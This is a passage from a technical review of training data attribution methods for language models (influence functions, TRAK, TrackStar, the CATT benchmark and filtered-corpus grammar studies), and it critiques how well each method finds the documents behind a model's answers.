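In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded that they mostly do not. They fine-tuned the open models Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B with LoRA and compared four ways of scoring the fine-tuning examples. Two were influence functions, LiSSA and a faster method called DataInf. The third was a plain product of gradients, and the fourth, RepSim, compared the model's internal representations of the texts. They counted a method as correct on a query if its top-ranked example came from the same class as the query.

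| What the method had to match, for Llama 2 7B | LiSSA, DataInf and gradient product | RepSim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 40 | 92.5–95% | 97.5% |
| Harmful examples, 20 out of 250 | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| One of ten grammar exercises | 14–39% | 100% |
| One of ten types of arithmetic problem | 98–99% | 100% |
| Examples with the same hidden trigger, one trigger | 72–73% | 100% |
| Examples with the same hidden trigger, five triggers | 26–43% | 100% |

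When 20 of the 250 examples were harmful, all three gradient-based methods were right less often than the 8% expected from choosing an example at random. When DataInf was used to trace instructions for insider trading, its top-ranked example was about recycling paper.

These tests score class membership, which similarity-based methods are well suited to find. They don't measure the effect of removing examples. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. The models trained on RepSim's selections did better on the grammar exercises and an emotion-recognition task. The results therefore count against these influence methods, though none of the tests used EK-FAC or required a model to infer anything from scattered evidence.

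The researchers suggest three causes, the most basic being that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples moved its parameters by a distance of 0.13 and made it comply with about 91% of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless examples also moved them by 0.13 but had almost no effect on safety.

This argument is not convincing, because the influence formula multiplies the change in parameters by the query's gradient, so the result depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. The two fine-tuned models were 0.18 apart. If each had moved 0.13 from the same starting point, they had moved almost at right angles to each other, so it isn't surprising that they behaved differently.

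A more technical explanation is that damping cancels the benefit of using curvature. Li and colleagues argue that the Hessian of a large model is close to zero in most directions. Adding the damping term λ then makes the inverse nearly the same in all those directions, so the influence function becomes a plain product of gradients. This fits their results, in which LiSSA and the gradient product nearly always had similar scores.

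But the few directions with high curvature are the ones the training documents constrain, and the documents' gradients lie mostly in those directions. If the curvature in one of them is 100 and λ is 1, the formula should divide by 101, so ignoring the curvature would make the result about 100 times too large. The scores may be similar only because LiSSA estimated the curvature poorly or because the damping was too strong.

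Their remaining explanation is that fine-tuned models may not have converged, which would make the gradients unreliable. The accuracy of the gradient-based methods varied during fine-tuning, while RepSim's stayed high. This agrees with what Bae and colleagues found about early stopping.

Later work mostly supports the view that the approximations are at fault. *Steering by Influence* repeats that the original formula is undefined for modern networks, and that the damped version gives exact answers only to the narrower question. MAGIC's accuracy on Gemma-2B suggests that the underlying idea can work on a language model if the calculation is exact. These findings don't make the influence methods that Li and colleagues tested any more reliable, and better approximations would not remove the error in the ridge example.

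### SOURCE and Bayesian influence functions

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolling* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE to deal with unfinished training and with training in several stages. Unrolling means following a document's effect through the training run, as MAGIC does. SOURCE approximates this by dividing training into a few segments and assuming that gradients and curvature stay about the same within each one.

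To see how this works, consider a single parameter with curvature h, trained for K steps at learning rate η. A document with gradient g moves it by about

−(1 − e^(−ηKh)) · g/h.

After long training, the term in brackets is close to 1, so the result is close to the ordinary influence formula, −g/h. After short training, the result is close to −ηKg, which depends only on the gradient. SOURCE calculates a version of this for each segment and accounts for later training overwriting some of the earlier effect.

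They reported that SOURCE predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in stages. SOURCE might also help with latent facts, because a document that the finished model predicts well has a small gradient at the end of training but may have had a large one earlier. However, Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* that unrolling methods need several checkpoints from the training run. An experimenter who plants a fact can save these, but most released models come without them.

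Kreer and colleagues avoid the Hessian by using a Bayesian influence function, which considers many models close to the trained one instead of a single set of parameters. The method takes small training steps with random noise added, while a penalty keeps the parameters near their starting point. At each step it records the loss on the document and on the query. The score is based on their covariance, which measures how much the two losses rise and fall together. If variants of the model that are worse at predicting the Santiago document also tend to be less likely to answer "Paris", the method credits the document for that answer.

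This covariance equals, up to sign, the rate at which the average query loss changes with the document's weight. It captures more of the loss's shape than the Hessian does, and it applies to every part of a network, including the attention layers that EK-FAC leaves out.

In retraining tests on an image classifier with about 2 million parameters, Bayesian influence functions and EK-FAC had similar linear datamodeling scores. The Bayesian method did slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse on larger ones, and both methods consistently beat gradient similarity. EK-FAC was about five times faster at this size. On the largest language models tested, the Bayesian method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of 400 passages and 18 queries. Kreer and colleagues did not have the compute to retrain those models, so they could only show a gain in speed there.

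Neither variant solves the problem of group effects, because both measure how the query result changes with a small change in one document's weight and predict the effect of removing a group by adding its members' scores. In the ridge example, the covariance gives exactly the same score of 0.00069 for each implicit document, and so the same predicted total of 0.069 instead of the actual 0.417.

The Bayesian approach could estimate a group effect directly. Removing a group changes how probable each of the nearby models is, and the experimenter could recalculate the average query score with the new probabilities. This might work well for a few documents. But for all 5,045 documents about City 50337, the calculation would depend on models that can't locate the city, and small random steps around a model that can locate it would almost never reach such models.

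## Gradient similarity, and how a document's evidence is averaged away

Gradient similarity leaves the curvature out of the influence formula and compares two gradients directly. Let g be the gradient of the loss on a document, as before, and r the gradient of the loss on the query's answer. A training step on the document moves the parameters by −ηg, where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, it lowers the query's loss by about η · rᵀg. The dot product rᵀg therefore estimates how much one more step on the document would help the model give that answer.

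### What the normalisations change

Most of the other methods in this family add corrections to the dot product.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | rᵀg |
| Gradient cosine | rᵀg / (‖r‖ · ‖g‖) |
| TracIn | Σₜ ηₜ · rₜᵀgₜ, summed over training steps or saved checkpoints t |
| TRAK | (1 − p) · φᵣᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_g |
| TrackStar | Cosine of R^(−½)P(r/√V) and R^(−½)P(g/√V) |

The dot product depends on the size of the document's gradient as well as its direction, so a long passage full of badly predicted words can outrank a short one about the fact. Gradient cosine divides by the size, so only the direction matters. When Chang and colleagues traced ordinary facts in an 8-billion-parameter model, this division alone raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.064 to 0.266.

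TracIn adds up dot products from several points in training, weighting each by the learning rate at that point. Like SOURCE, it can therefore credit documents whose gradients have shrunk by the end of training.

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, treat the network as a much simpler model, a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients:

1. They take the gradient of the log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], instead of the loss, where p is the probability of the correct answer.
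2. They compress each gradient with a random projection. In the table, φᵣ and φ_g are the compressed gradients of the query and the document.
3. They multiply by (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹, where Φ holds the compressed gradients of all the documents. This reduces the weight of directions that many documents share and serves as an approximation to the curvature.
4. They multiply by 1 − p for the document, which converts an effect on log-odds into an effect on the ordinary loss.

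The full method also averages over models trained on random subsets of the data, partly to handle duplicates, and sets small scores to zero. This last step could delete most of the evidence for City 50337, just as the penalty in random-subset regression could.

TrackStar, the method of Chang and colleagues, divides each entry of the gradient by its typical size, √V, which the optimizer has already recorded. It then applies a random projection, P, and a correction, R^(−½), before taking the cosine. They calculate R from a mixture of training and query gradients, so that anything the queries share, such as their template, counts for less. Including the query gradients raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.295 to 0.365.

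Even with these corrections, a high score may reflect only similar text. In *Select or Project?*, Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) paraphrased about 1,000 examples from a language model's fine-tuning data and used gradient cosine to pick out each original from five candidates, which succeeded 99.3% of the time. When they paraphrased only the prompt and let the model write a new answer, the success rate was 21.8%, barely above the 20% expected by chance. This isn't clearly an error, because the original example may not have been the main influence on the new answer. The result is still relevant here because a question about City 50337 also differs in wording and content from the documents that taught the model the answer.

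### A benchmark that changes one property at a time

Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT) to find out which properties of a training set make attribution fail. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open 4-billion-parameter model released in February 2026, on two kinds of invented fact.

In a function binding, a function such as f2 returns v2 for every input. Both names were added to the model's vocabulary. Each document is 109 to 170 words long and written in one of seven styles, such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet or a file of unit tests. The query uses an input and a phrase that none of these documents contain, such as "The output of f2(67) is". One version of the benchmark pairs each document with a one-line distractor that has the query's phrase and the same answer, v2, but a different function.

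A routing rule sends a category of objects to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch, depending on one of four properties. For example, luggage with a red strap might go to Birch whether or not it is torn, heavy or locked. The query describes an object the documents don't mention, such as a valise, with a combination of properties they don't show.

The main experiments used 50 facts and up to 50 documents per fact. The models learned most of the facts. Accuracy on function bindings was 89% with one document per fact and 100% with five or more, and between 78% and 99% when the training set included distractors. Accuracy on routing rules rose from 69% with three documents per rule to 96% with 50. A general failure to learn the facts therefore can't explain the low recall in the following table.

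| Method | Bindings, 1 document per fact | Bindings, 10 | Bindings, 50 | Bindings with distractors, average | Routing rules, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| TracIn | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
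| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

The values are Recall@N, where N is the number of documents per fact. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

As the number of documents per fact rises from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall falls from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Yu and colleagues attribute this to redundancy, but the model also read each document fewer times. They kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so it read each document 200 times when there was one per fact and only four times when there were 50. TRAK's recall also fell less when the gradients were compressed less, from 0.97 to 0.51 with about 127,000 numbers per gradient instead of 4,000. Yu and colleagues ran TRAK on a single model, without the averaging across models that Park and colleagues included partly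 to handle redundant data.

The number of facts mattered less than redundancy for most methods. EK-FAC was an exception. With ten documents per binding, its recall fell from 0.67 for 50 facts to 0.22 for 100, a larger drop than the one from redundancy.

Distractors hurt performance the most. When Yu and colleagues compared each source document with the distractors for the same query, none of the gradient-based methods did better than chance. Part of the reason is that the standard document score averages over tokens (words or pieces of words), and a source document has about 240 tokens while a distractor has about 12. Summing the token scores instead raised EK-FAC's recall with distractors from 0.06 to 0.44.

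BM25 benefited from the distinctive function names and rule vocabulary. RepSim had scored close to 100% when any example from the right class counted as correct. On CATT, which requires finding the documents about one particular fact, it reached only 0.10 on function bindings and 0.00 with distractors.

### Why a well-learned token nearly disappears

BM25's success shows that the documents can be identified as sources from their text. Yu and colleagues therefore looked at the scores of individual tokens to see where the gradient-based methods lose this information.

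The usual training loss, called cross-entropy, is −log p for each token, where p is the probability the model gave it. The alternative they consider is the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. As p changes, the first loss changes at a rate of −1/p and the second at a rate of −1/[p(1 − p)]. The first rate is the second multiplied by 1 − p. Since p depends on the parameters in the same way in both cases, the same is true of the gradients:

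∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇(negative log-odds).

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the token's cross-entropy gradient is only 1% of its log-odds gradient. For a token with a probability of 0.2, it is 80%. If the two tokens have log-odds gradients of equal size, the cross-entropy gradient of the poorly predicted token is 80 times as large.

This makes sense during training, because the model has little left to learn from a token it already predicts well. But it is a problem for attribution, because the tokens that state a fact may be the ones the model has learned best, and they then contribute almost nothing to the document's score.

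Averaging makes this worse. Suppose ten of a source document's 240 tokens carry the fact. Each of the ten would score 5 with log-odds gradients, but the model predicts each with a probability of 0.99, so each scores 0.05 with cross-entropy. For simplicity, we assume that the other 230 tokens have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under both losses. In an unrelated document, all 240 tokens have random scores like these.

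| How the document is scored | Source document | Unrelated document | Typical random variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.002 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Cross-entropy, ten highest tokens | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.21 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Log-odds, ten highest tokens | 5 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

With cross-entropy gradients, the evidence can't be distinguished from the noise. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens doesn't help, because the ten evidence tokens are not among them. Log-odds gradients make the evidence detectable, and discarding the other tokens then separates the two documents clearly.

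The measured results show a similar pattern. In one trained model, on function bindings with distractors and 50 documents per fact, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01 with the standard score. Keeping the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00.

### The two corrections

Yu and colleagues recommend both calculating the document's gradients from the log-odds loss and averaging only the k highest token scores. They leave each method's curvature estimate unchanged, except in TRAK, which calculates its own from the same gradients. With k set to 10, the two changes together raised recall by 35 percentage points for TrackStar and 72 for the gradient dot product, averaged over both kinds of fact and the version with distractors. The gains for the other four methods they tested with both changes fell between these two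 figures.

TRAK already uses log-odds, so the correction only removes the factor of 1 − p. This factor badly distorted the weighting when the pool contained distractors. It was between 0.17 and 0.20 for the distractors but below 0.01 for the source documents, which the model had memorised, so each distractor got about 20 to 30 times as much weight as a source document.

Function bindings became almost trivial, with the dot product, EK-FAC and a version of TracIn that supports token scores all reaching at least 0.99, with or without distractors. Routing rules remained difficult, although the dot product rose from 0.04 to 0.31 and EK-FAC from 0.19 to 0.55. TrackStar still scored only 0.13 with distractors, possibly because its normalisation favours short documents, though Yu and colleagues did not verify this.

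In one routing-rule document, the highest cross-entropy scores were on the names of items. With log-odds, the highest scores were on the words for the outcome, and the document rose from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500. The best value of k was larger for routing rules than for function bindings. Someone tracing a real model would have no answer key to help them choose k.

An earlier result suggests that the log-odds correction may not work everywhere. Chang and colleagues tested log-odds gradients on their pretrained model, multiplying them by 1 − p either for every token or once per passage. The per-token version, which turns the gradients back into cross-entropy gradients, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.122. The per-passage version, which keeps the tokens' relative log-odds weights, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.001.

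The difference may come from how well each model had learned its documents. In CATT, the models were trained on the same short texts many times and predicted the key tokens confidently. In a pretrained model, the most predictable tokens are probably grammatical words and parts of common phrases, and log-odds gradients would amplify these tokens. Neither paper tests this explanation.

### Removing the documents and retraining

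Recall in CATT measures whether a method finds the documents the experimenters wrote. Yu and colleagues also tested whether the corrected rankings identify documents that a model's correct answers depend on. Their removal test used FTRACE-TREX, a dataset of real facts with 1.56 million training examples from Wikipedia. They fine-tuned mT5-small, a 300-million-parameter model, and selected 50 facts that it had learned during fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the 11,522 highest-ranked examples, less than 1% of the data, and retrained the model. Models retrained without any removal answered about 86% of the questions correctly.

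| Method for choosing what to remove | Fall in accuracy, original score | Fall in accuracy, log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8 points | 40 points |
| EK-FAC | 30 points | 44 points |
| Gradient dot product | 7 points | 22 points |
| BM25 | 15 points | – |
| All examples labelled as stating the facts | 9 points | – |

The log-odds correction helped here. Keeping only the top ten tokens made little further difference, raising EK-FAC's figure to 46 and the dot product's to 23.

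The bottom row is the most interesting for latent facts. After Yu and colleagues removed every example labelled as stating one of the 50 facts, the models still answered roughly three quarters of the questions. Removing TRAK's corrected selection hurt performance far more, even though the selection contained only 24% of those examples and would have scored poorly against an answer key made of explicit statements.

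The models may have inferred some of these facts from indirect evidence, such as a person's nationality from their name. They may also have been trained on statements that the labels missed, or learned which answers are common for a given type of question. The corrected rankings do seem to include examples that teach common answers, because removing them also lowered accuracy on other facts of the same type by 8 to 15 points. Accuracy on the 50 selected facts fell about three times as much, so the rankings were still fairly specific.

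### From stated facts to latent ones

CATT contains no latent facts. Every document about a function states the value it returns. Every document about a routing rule lists eight worked cases with their outcomes, then states the rule in words. A reader could infer the rule from the cases alone, but no document gives only cases, so the benchmark can't test whether a method would find such a document. Yu and colleagues leave the study of support that is scattered across several concepts to future work.

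What the corrections would do for a latent fact is therefore a matter of inference. Within a single layer, the score for a pair of tokens, one from the document and one from the query, is the product of two similarities:

(similarity of the layer's inputs) × (similarity of the gradients at its outputs).

A document stating that f2 returns v2 can match the query on both, since it has the same function name before the same answer, while a distractor has the right answer after the wrong name. This difference probably explains why the corrected methods could tell the two apart so well. On function bindings, the answer was 5 to 11 times as common among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens as in its text overall, and no other type of token stood out.

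For City 50337, any match between "11,800" in a document and "Paris" in the query has to come from parts of the network that represent where the city is, before the model turns that location into a number or a name. If the model uses its learned link between City 50337 and Paris to predict distances, a change that makes "11,800" more likely could also strengthen that link, and the document would get a positive score.

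In that case, keeping only the top tokens would help with long documents. Suppose a 600-word travel article mentions the distance from Santiago to City 50337 in one sentence. The average score over the article would be close to zero even if the tokens of "11,800" had high scores, but selecting the top ten tokens would recover them. The original Locations documents are short questions and answers, so they have much less text to dilute the evidence.

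The log-odds correction is less promising for these documents because it can amplify their format much more than their evidence. The distances include random error, so a model that hasn't memorised the documents can't predict the exact numbers with confidence. If it gives "11,800" a probability of 0.05, the correction increases the gradient for that number by only about 5%. If it gives the word "kilometres" a probability of 0.99, the correction increases the gradient for that word a hundredfold.

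The Coins task has a similar problem. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 75%. With cross-entropy, a head pushes this probability up with a strength of 0.25, and a tail pushes it down with a strength of 0.75. This matches the actual evidence between a 70% coin and an 80% coin quite well, since a tail is about three times as strong evidence against the 80% coin as a head is for it. With log-odds, both results push with a strength of 1. The factor of 1 − p hides facts the model has memorised, but here it is useful because it reflects how surprising each result was.

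Selecting the highest token scores also discards negative ones. In Coins, evidence against the query's answer would appear as a negative score on the result of the flip. An average of the top ten tokens could omit that score and make the document look neutral.

Neither correction can help if the evidence exists only in the combination of documents. In the earlier example with two numbers, the gradient of the document about y was orthogonal to the gradient of the query about x. If every token in that document scores zero, the average of the top ten is also zero, and it stays zero after dividing by 1 − p. The connection between y and x appears only in the curvature, which a dot product leaves out.

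A modified version of the routing rules could test this directly. Each category has eight possible rules, because any of the four properties could decide the outcome, in either direction. If each document contained a single worked case and no statement of the rule, one document would rule out four of the eight, and three well-chosen documents would be enough to identify the rule.

The model might not learn it, though. When Yu and colleagues trained on one document per rule, with all eight cases and the rule itself in words, accuracy was only 55%, and chance is 50%. The modified version would probably need many more documents. A version based on City 50337 would be harder still, because the model would also have to keep its knowledge of geography. The CATT models that Yu and colleagues tested for general knowledge lost 16 to 30 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects,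 during fine-tuning.

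## How explicit and indirect sources rank in measured tests

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have run an attribution method on planted latent facts and checked its ranking against a list of the documents that carried the evidence. Some studies have part of this design. In CATT, the experimenters planted every fact and know all of its sources, but the documents state the facts explicitly. The same is true of FakeWiki, the benchmark in *DataDignity* (2026), which consists of 3,537 encyclopedia articles that language models wrote about nonexistent people, places and things. Researchers train a model further on these articles and test whether an attribution method can find the article behind a given answer. Varied prompts and distractors on the same topics make text search harder, but the correct article still supports the answer by itself.

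*Tell, don't show* (2023) compared models trained with and without chosen sets of documents. This measures the effect of each set as a whole but produces no ranking of individual documents to check.

The nearest evidence about indirect sources comes from grammar, where models can learn a rule without direct examples of it.

### Removing the direct examples of a rule

In filtered-corpus training, researchers delete every sentence that contains a certain construction, train a model on the rest and test whether it has learned the construction anyway. Patil and colleagues (2024) did this for 15 constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models Can Generalize from Indirect Evidence*. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence each. One pair contrasts "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" with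 the same sentence ending in "herself". Removing the direct examples generally had a modest effect on accuracy.

Removing sentences as a group doesn't show which remaining sentences made up for them. Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested specific guesses about this kind of substitution for phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which models could learn partly from related phrases. Their approach can only test guesses that researchers already have.

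In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues used influence functions to search for the sentences without a guess. They trained five models with 67 million parameters from scratch on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia, changing only the initial parameters. For each of the same 15 constructions and each model, they took these steps:

1. They measured the model's preference on several hundred BLiMP pairs. The margin, m, is the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one. They traced the average of −log σ(m), where σ converts the margin into a number between 0 and 1. (Accuracy has no useful gradient, because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves it the same.)
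2. They used EK-FAC to score every training sentence, and normalised the scores so that sentences with large gradients would not dominate.
3. They set aside the direct evidence, which is every sentence that matches a hand-written filter for the construction.
4. They took the 60,000 highest-scoring sentences that remained, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence.
5. They retrained the model without those sentences, using the same initial parameters and data order, and tested it on new BLiMP pairs of the same type.

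For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing the random sentences did, for all 15 constructions in all five models. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

Removing a construction's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that construction by a median of 11.4 points, while removing another construction's indirect evidence lowered it by 0.3. The sentences identified by the ranking therefore helped with that construction specifically, not just with grammar in general.

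This is the best available evidence that an influence ranking can find indirect sources that a model depended on. Unlike in a test on a planted fact, nobody knows the full set of sentences that carried the evidence. Retraining showed that the 60,000 sentences selected by the ranking mattered as a group, but not how many of them did nothing or how many important sentences the ranking missed.

Dai and colleagues also chose how many sentences to remove. For two constructions, removing only the top 20,000 produced about 60% of the extra drop they got from removing 60,000. Higher-ranked sentences seem to matter more on average, but lower-ranked ones clearly contribute too.

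### How indirect the sentences were

Some of the evidence classed as indirect is close to direct. One test pair contrasts "Raymond is selling this sketch" with "Raymond is selling this sketches", and the indirect evidence for it includes "It is not positioned to compete with those products". This sentence also has a demonstrative that agrees with its noun ("those products"). It passed the filter only because "products" was not on a list of 450 nouns taken from BLiMP. The filters for passives and for one kind of subject–verb agreement use word lists in the same way. For these constructions, the test is closer to finding a reworded explicit document than to finding an implicit one.

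Other examples are less similar to the test sentences. For sentences such as "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves", the indirect evidence includes "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves". In both, the pronoun has to agree with the subject despite another noun nearby, but the training sentence has no relative clause.

The indirect evidence shared few words with the test pairs. Its average BM25 score was only 1.15 to 1.33 times that of the random sentences. But it met the filter's structural conditions more often than the random sentences did, by a median factor of 4.7 across the 11 constructions where the comparison was possible. The researchers did not check a sample of the indirect evidence by hand, so some direct examples that the filters missed may have added to the effect.

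### When accuracy falls below chance

The largest drops need a different interpretation from the smaller ones because they took accuracy below the score of about 50% expected from guessing. For sentences in which "only" permits a word such as "ever", accuracy was 84% after the random removal and 42% after the removal of the indirect evidence. For sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", it fell from 51% to 6%, which means the model had not simply lost the rule but consistently preferred the wrong sentence.

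Removing the highest-scoring sentences could cause this even if the model had never learned the rule, because those sentences push most strongly towards the right answer and the sentences that push the other way stay in the corpus. Similarly, in the Coins task, removing all the heads documents for a fair coin would lead a model trained on the rest to conclude that the coin always lands tails. This would show that the heads documents influenced the original model, but that model had learned that the coin was fair from the heads and tails documents together.

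Dai and colleagues warn that when a model has barely learned a construction, the removal may only shift its preferences about the sentence templates in BLiMP. The extra drop was generally larger for constructions that the original models had learned less well, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

The well-learned constructions give safer evidence. The original models scored above 85% on seven of the 15, and the extra drop on those seven was between 3 and 12 points. All seven stayed above 78% after the removal, so the models lost part of an ability they clearly had but kept most of it. This suggests that the 60,000 sentences were only part of the support for it.

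### What the direct evidence and text search controls show

Five constructions had at least 60,000 direct examples, so for these the researchers could remove 60,000 direct examples instead. They also removed the 60,000 indirect sentences with the highest BM25 scores. The table gives accuracy after each removal. Its last column gives the share of direct examples that the direct removal took out, calculated from the filter's counts.

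| Construction | Random | Indirect, by influence | Indirect, by BM25 | Direct, random sample | Share of direct examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase | 90.1% | 80.4% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 13% |
| Agreement with regular and irregular plurals | 93.1% | 89.9% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 21% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 72.5% | 40.1% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 34% |
| Passives | 86.6% | 80.8% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 57% |
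| Agreement across a relative clause | 76.5% | 64.2% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 87% |

In every row, removing the direct examples did less harm than removing the indirect ones. This doesn't show that indirect sentences matter more, because the indirect sentences removed were the highest-scoring ones in the corpus, while the direct examples were a random sample. Dai and colleagues did not run the fairer comparison, which would remove the 60,000 highest-scoring direct examples.

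The last column is consistent with another explanation, redundancy, in which the remaining direct examples substitute for the missing ones. Compared with random removal, removing direct examples lowered the score by 0.1, 0.8, 1.2, 2.6 and 7.4 points from the top row to the bottom, so the drop grew with the share removed. Five constructions are too few to be sure, especially since they also differ in difficulty.

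The sentences that BM25 chose made almost no difference. The clearest exception among the 15 constructions was questions such as "Should I ever join?", where accuracy fell from 33% to 23%. The evidence here shares no distinctive name with the query, unlike the documents about CATT's planted functions, and overlap in ordinary words with the test sentences poorly predicted which sentences mattered.

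### Which kind ranks higher

Dai and colleagues also ranked the whole corpus, direct evidence included, and counted how much of the top of the ranking was direct. Four of the 15 constructions show the range:

| Test sentence | Direct share of the corpus | Of the top 100 | Of the top 1,000 | Of the top 60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There aren't many lights darkening" | 1.17% | 90.0% | 60.9% | 14.9% |
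| "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | 18.30% | 71.0% | 51.5% | 34.1% |
| "Craig explored that grocery store" | 0.47% | 24.8% | 17.9% | 3.8% |
| "A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves" | 0.01% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Direct examples made up a majority of the top 100 sentences for four of the 15 constructions, but never more than 34.1% of the top 60,000. Someone who read only the top 100 for the first construction would conclude that the model learned it from direct examples, but would conclude the opposite after reading all 60,000.

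Much of the change arises because the corpus contains only about 29,000 direct examples of the first construction, which could fill at most 48% of the top 60,000 places. About 31% of these examples are in the top 60,000, compared with the 2.5% expected from a random ranking. A direct example is therefore much more likely than an indirect sentence to rank highly, but most high-ranking sentences are still indirect because the corpus has so many more of them.

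No document states a planted latent fact, so a test using one would have no explicit documents to compare with the implicit ones. For a pool that contains both, the grammar result suggests that which kind ranks higher will depend on how far down the list the experimenter looks and how many documents of each kind there are. Reporting the share of each kind found at several cut-offs would avoid this ambiguity.

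### Splitting a corpus by what it contains

Sindlinger and colleagues focused their test on explicit sources. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a real fact, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that contain the property. They then selected the queries that only the first model answered correctly. For these queries, they treated the removed sentences as the correct sources.

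The researchers trained GPT-2-style models with up to 356 million parameters on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They used gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC (EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction) to score a sample of about 5 million training sentences. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect sentence, they subtracted a training sentence's influence on the incorrect one from its influence on the correct one. This cancels influence on what the pair has in common.

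The table shows the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the construction, for the model trained on the most text.

| Construction | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 37% | 15% | 50% |
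| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions. TrackStar did best on facts, but no method exceeded 35% on the larger general corpus or 26% on Wikipedia. BM25 found direct examples of reflexives such as "himself" every time and about equalled the best method on "Which girls ran?", but it did worse on the other two constructions and on facts. It did poorly on facts because the correct and incorrect statements differ only in the answer, so after the subtraction BM25 searches only for the answer's name.

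The sentences without the construction were often related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" could also help, because it links "boy" with a masculine pronoun. Such sentences could be indirect evidence, but Sindlinger and colleagues only identified them by their features and counted them, without removing them and retraining the model. Dai and colleagues did test whether sentences of this kind mattered as a group.

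Some results suggest that K-FAC ranks examples partly by their resemblance to the query. When it found a direct example of a reflexive or a "which" question, the example nearly always shared the query's key word. A query with "himself", for instance, led to other sentences with "himself". For queries that the full model had learned but the reduced model had not, K-FAC usually found more direct examples than for other queries, as it should. But the difference was small for reflexives and "which" questions, so K-FAC found almost as many direct examples when they had apparently taught the model nothing about the query.

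The answer keys were also imperfect. In a hand-checked sample for "which" questions, the filter had 62% precision and 62% recall, so some of the apparent mistakes in that row may be mistakes in the key.

### Why the design leaves out latent facts

This kind of test favours explicit sources because of how its facts are chosen. The facts came from BEAR, a set of 7,731 statements that each link two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. The researchers kept only facts whose two entities appear together in at least ten sentences of the training corpus. City 50337 and Paris never appear together in the Locations data, so their connection would not qualify.

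On Wikipedia, 3,221 facts met the criterion. The full model learned 659 of them, meaning it chose the right answer for all three wordings of the question. For those 659, the researchers removed every sentence that mentions both entities, as well as sentences that mention only one, unless that entity was very common. A model trained on the remaining text still got 398 of the 659 right, or about 60%.

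The attribution test excludes those 398 facts, which are the ones most likely to have had indirect support. It includes a query only if the model fails without the sentences in the answer key, so it leaves out facts that the model can learn from other evidence. Running the attribution methods on these facts would have shown which sources the methods rank highly when the obvious ones are unnecessary, although there would be no answer key to judge the ranking.

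It isn't clear how many of the 398 the model inferred. It might have guessed some from the typical answers to such questions, and the filters might have missed some statements. Removing sentences about one fact can also make another easier to get right. For example, a model that has never seen Warsaw can't wrongly choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic.

The selection is also noisy. The reduced model correctly answered 158 facts that the full model had got wrong. Removing evidence shouldn't teach a model new facts, so many of these changes probably came from interference like the Warsaw example or from random differences between the two training runs, which used different data orders. The same causes must account for some of the 261 facts that the reduced model lost, which made up the attribution test. If the removed sentences weren't responsible for losing a fact, a method that ranked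 them low would be right but would score badly. The researchers trained each model with only one seed, so they couldn't tell which facts were lost because of the removal and which were lost for other reasons.

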